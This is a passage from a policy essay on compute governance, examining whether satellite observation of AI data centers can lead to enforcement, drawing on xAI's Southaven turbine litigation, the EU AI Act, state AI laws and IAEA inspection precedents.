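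The ruling did not shut the plant down. The case history in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* runs to 30 October and includes no decision on the injunction. Under the state's timetable, up to 58 temporary turbines could still be running in early December 2026.

The state is also letting xAI build the permanent plant. In March it issued a permit for 41 turbines, which the NAACP (2026) condemned. The permit board upheld the permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026).

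Mississippi does penalise the company when it thinks a state rule applies. In November, state regulators detailed penalties for starting work on the Southaven data center facilities without water permits. The company had already told investors that the penalties could reach $6.1 million, according to the Daily Press's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026).

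In the turbine dispute, regulators in both states and at EPA could decline to act on what outsiders had found, but Judge Brown had to act because a court must rule on a suit brought before it. Before her decisions, the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that a ruling for the plaintiffs would confirm that private enforcement can continue even when a state agency has approved the conduct. Her rulings support that conclusion, though the Justice Department is still contesting them.

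The suit was possible because a law already required permits for large sources of air pollution. An outsider who finds that a data center has twice its declared computing capacity has no similar law to enforce.

### What the AI laws do with outside evidence

The EU's AI Act and the recent American state laws apply to developers of very large models. These laws measure a model's size by the number of operations used to train it, which only the developer knows exactly.

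Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. An outsider can influence the process only indirectly. Article 90 allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for stricter regulation. The Commission may then demand information from the company. A company that refuses or supplies false information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

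A satellite image could eventually lead to a binding demand, but the observer would first have to persuade the panel to send an alert, and the Commission could then decide not to act on it. The image would also be weak evidence on its own, because a large building in Texas doesn't show that a particular model sold in Europe crossed the threshold.

Under California's SB 53, anyone can tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", such as a death caused by a developer losing control of its model. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. An undeclared extension to a data center would not count as such an incident.

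New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who had seen Epoch AI's estimates could ask a developer about them. But neither the New York nor the Illinois law makes an outsider's estimate of a data center's size grounds for a state investigation.

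These laws apply to any developer that trains a large enough model, whether or not it discloses the training. In practice, officials will usually learn of the training from the developer. A state attorney general could use outside evidence to open a case against a developer that didn't disclose the training, but isn't required to.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 of the chips in the example above, or a 140-megawatt site. An outsider's estimate from satellite images could then have contradicted a company's filing, much as methane plumes seen by satellite contradicted operators' emission reports in New Mexico. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

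### An international inspector and the nuclear precedent

Several proposals would give an international body the authority that these laws lack. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency) for efforts to build superintelligence. The new body would inspect systems and require audits of any project above a certain level of capability or computing power.

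*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Participating countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. The EU's methane rules for importers also use market access to apply pressure.

Observers can't tell from a building what its owner trained, and other proposals try to solve this problem. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit describes chips that would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training. Inspectors could compare these copies with the developer's account of the training run. The inspectors would also have to track who owned the chips, so that nobody could train a model on undeclared ones.

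*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) treats satellite images and energy monitoring as methods outsiders can use without a country's cooperation, while inspections depend on access. Outside observation would help inspectors decide where to go, but they would have to inspect the site to establish what the computers were doing.

The IAEA already combines these roles for nuclear material. Under its statute, inspectors who find that a country has broken its commitments report to the director general, who informs the Board of Governors. The Board must call on the country to remedy the violation and must report it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. It can also withdraw the agency's assistance and suspend the country's membership rights, but it can't force a government to dismantle anything. Only the Security Council can impose binding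 sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

Iran's case began with information from outsiders. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak, and an American research institute published satellite images of them that December. IAEA inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003. The agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed sanctions that December, more than four years after the first disclosure, and Iran continued to enrich uranium.

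The process stopped sooner in Syria's case. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011 over an undeclared reactor, but the Council took no action.

Even so, Iran had to answer questions about the images because it had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and had promised to declare its nuclear material. The agency could compare the images with those declarations. A company can ignore such questions when an image of its data center appears online. A similar agency for AI would need a treaty under which countries declare their large computing sites and admit inspectors.

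### A data center alert, step by step

Suppose a company announces a data center of 200 megawatts, and a research group finds enough cooling equipment for 400. With the chips in the earlier example, the larger site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten days instead of 20. The group tries to follow the same steps as MARS:

| Step | What happens | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Images show the extra cooling equipment | Yes, with a margin of error |
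| Attribute | Permits and land records identify the owner | Usually, though another company may rent the computers |
| Notify | The group looks for an office to alert | No, because no office has the task of receiving such alerts |
| Respond | The company explains the difference, or stays silent | Only if it wants to |
| Repair | The company corrects its figure or reduces its capacity | Unclear, because it may not have broken a rule |
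| Verify | The group checks later images | Partly, because images show the equipment but not its use |

The first gap is in notification. The group could write to the company, the EU's AI Office or a state attorney general, but none of them has agreed to handle the alert. This would be the easiest gap to close. A government could name a focal point, as many have for methane, although that alone doesn't guarantee a reply.

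The company might have a good explanation. It may have installed spare cooling for hot days, built early for chips arriving next year, or announced only the power for its computers while the research group estimated the total for the site. An official with the right to see electricity bills could check most of this quickly, while the research group would have to keep taking pictures.

The problem at the repair step is harder to fix. When MARS finds an unlit flare, everyone agrees that the operator should relight it. But a 400-megawatt data center may have every permit it needs, and its owner may not have broken the law by announcing a smaller figure in a press release. Before anyone could demand a remedy, a law would have to require the owner to declare the site's capacity accurately or limit what the owner could do with the site.

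### Where the comparison with methane fails

Methane does harm whatever the reason for its release, but a data center that trains a dangerous model can look the same from above as one that serves a popular chatbot. The turbines in Southaven are much more like a methane leak, because their exhaust is itself harmful and an existing law covers it.

Methane operators also have a financial incentive to act, because they can sometimes sell the gas they save by repairing a leak. A company that corrects its compute figures gets no such return, and it may reveal its plans to competitors or become subject to rules that apply above a threshold. If few operators respond to MARS even when repairs can pay for themselves, a voluntary alert system for data centers might have an even lower response rate.

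In other respects the task is easier. MARS covers sources in dozens of countries, and IMEO often struggles to identify their owners. Only a few companies build the largest AI data centers, and journalists can already name most of them. One official could handle every alert, so a heavy caseload would not excuse failing to respond. Owners also couldn't reply, as gas companies often can, that the problem ended before the alert arrived, because a data center takes many months to build and stays in place.

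The small number of companies also has a drawback. MARS can reduce emissions even if most recipients ignore its alerts, because each repaired leak helps. But if three of four leading AI developers answered every question about their data centers and the fourth refused, outsiders would have learned nothing about the fourth, which might be the one they have most reason to worry about.

Data center owners can also try to avoid detection, whereas most methane leaks are accidents. A company could spread its computing across several ordinary-looking sites, put cooling equipment under a roof or rent capacity from others. A site that uses hundreds of megawatts would still be difficult to hide because it needs a grid connection or its own power plant.

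### Is observation worthless if nobody has to respond?

A sceptic could argue that it is, in four steps:

1. Observation reduces a risk only if it changes what someone does.
2. A company that has understated its computing capacity gains nothing by correcting the figure.
3. No official has to make the company correct it.
4. Therefore nobody will act, and the observation is worthless.

The first premise is sound if it includes changes made in advance. A company that expects Epoch AI to photograph its site has less reason to announce a false figure. This deterrence is hard to measure because there is no record of the false figures that companies chose not to announce. It also depends on the company having something to lose, and xAI's behaviour in Southaven suggests that bad publicity alone may not be enough.

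Investors, lenders and electricity suppliers rely on the company's figures, so they have reasons to care whether a data center is the size its owner claims. A company that misleads its investors can also face legal action under securities law. But these groups mostly worry that a site will be smaller than promised or finished late. They may not mind if it is larger, which matters most for AI safety.

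The third premise is accurate for the AI laws described above, but the conclusion doesn't follow. People sometimes act without an obligation, as the Algerian operator did when it ended its long-running leak after MARS alerts. In Southaven, the NAACP had no duty to act either, but it used its right to sue and obtained a ruling that no regulator had been willing to make. A law could give outsiders a similar right to sue over compute declarations without obliging an official to investigate every satellite image.

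Observations can also become useful later. Penalties under the Clean Air Act depend on the number of days a violation lasts, so dated evidence of which turbines were running could affect how much xAI owes if it loses. A picture of a data center taken in 2026 can't prove a breach of a reporting duty that begins in 2028, but it could help an inspector check a company's first declaration.

The IAEA used outside evidence this way in North Korea. After the country declared its nuclear material in 1992, inspectors found their samples didn't match the declaration, and American satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites. The agency demanded access to both in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
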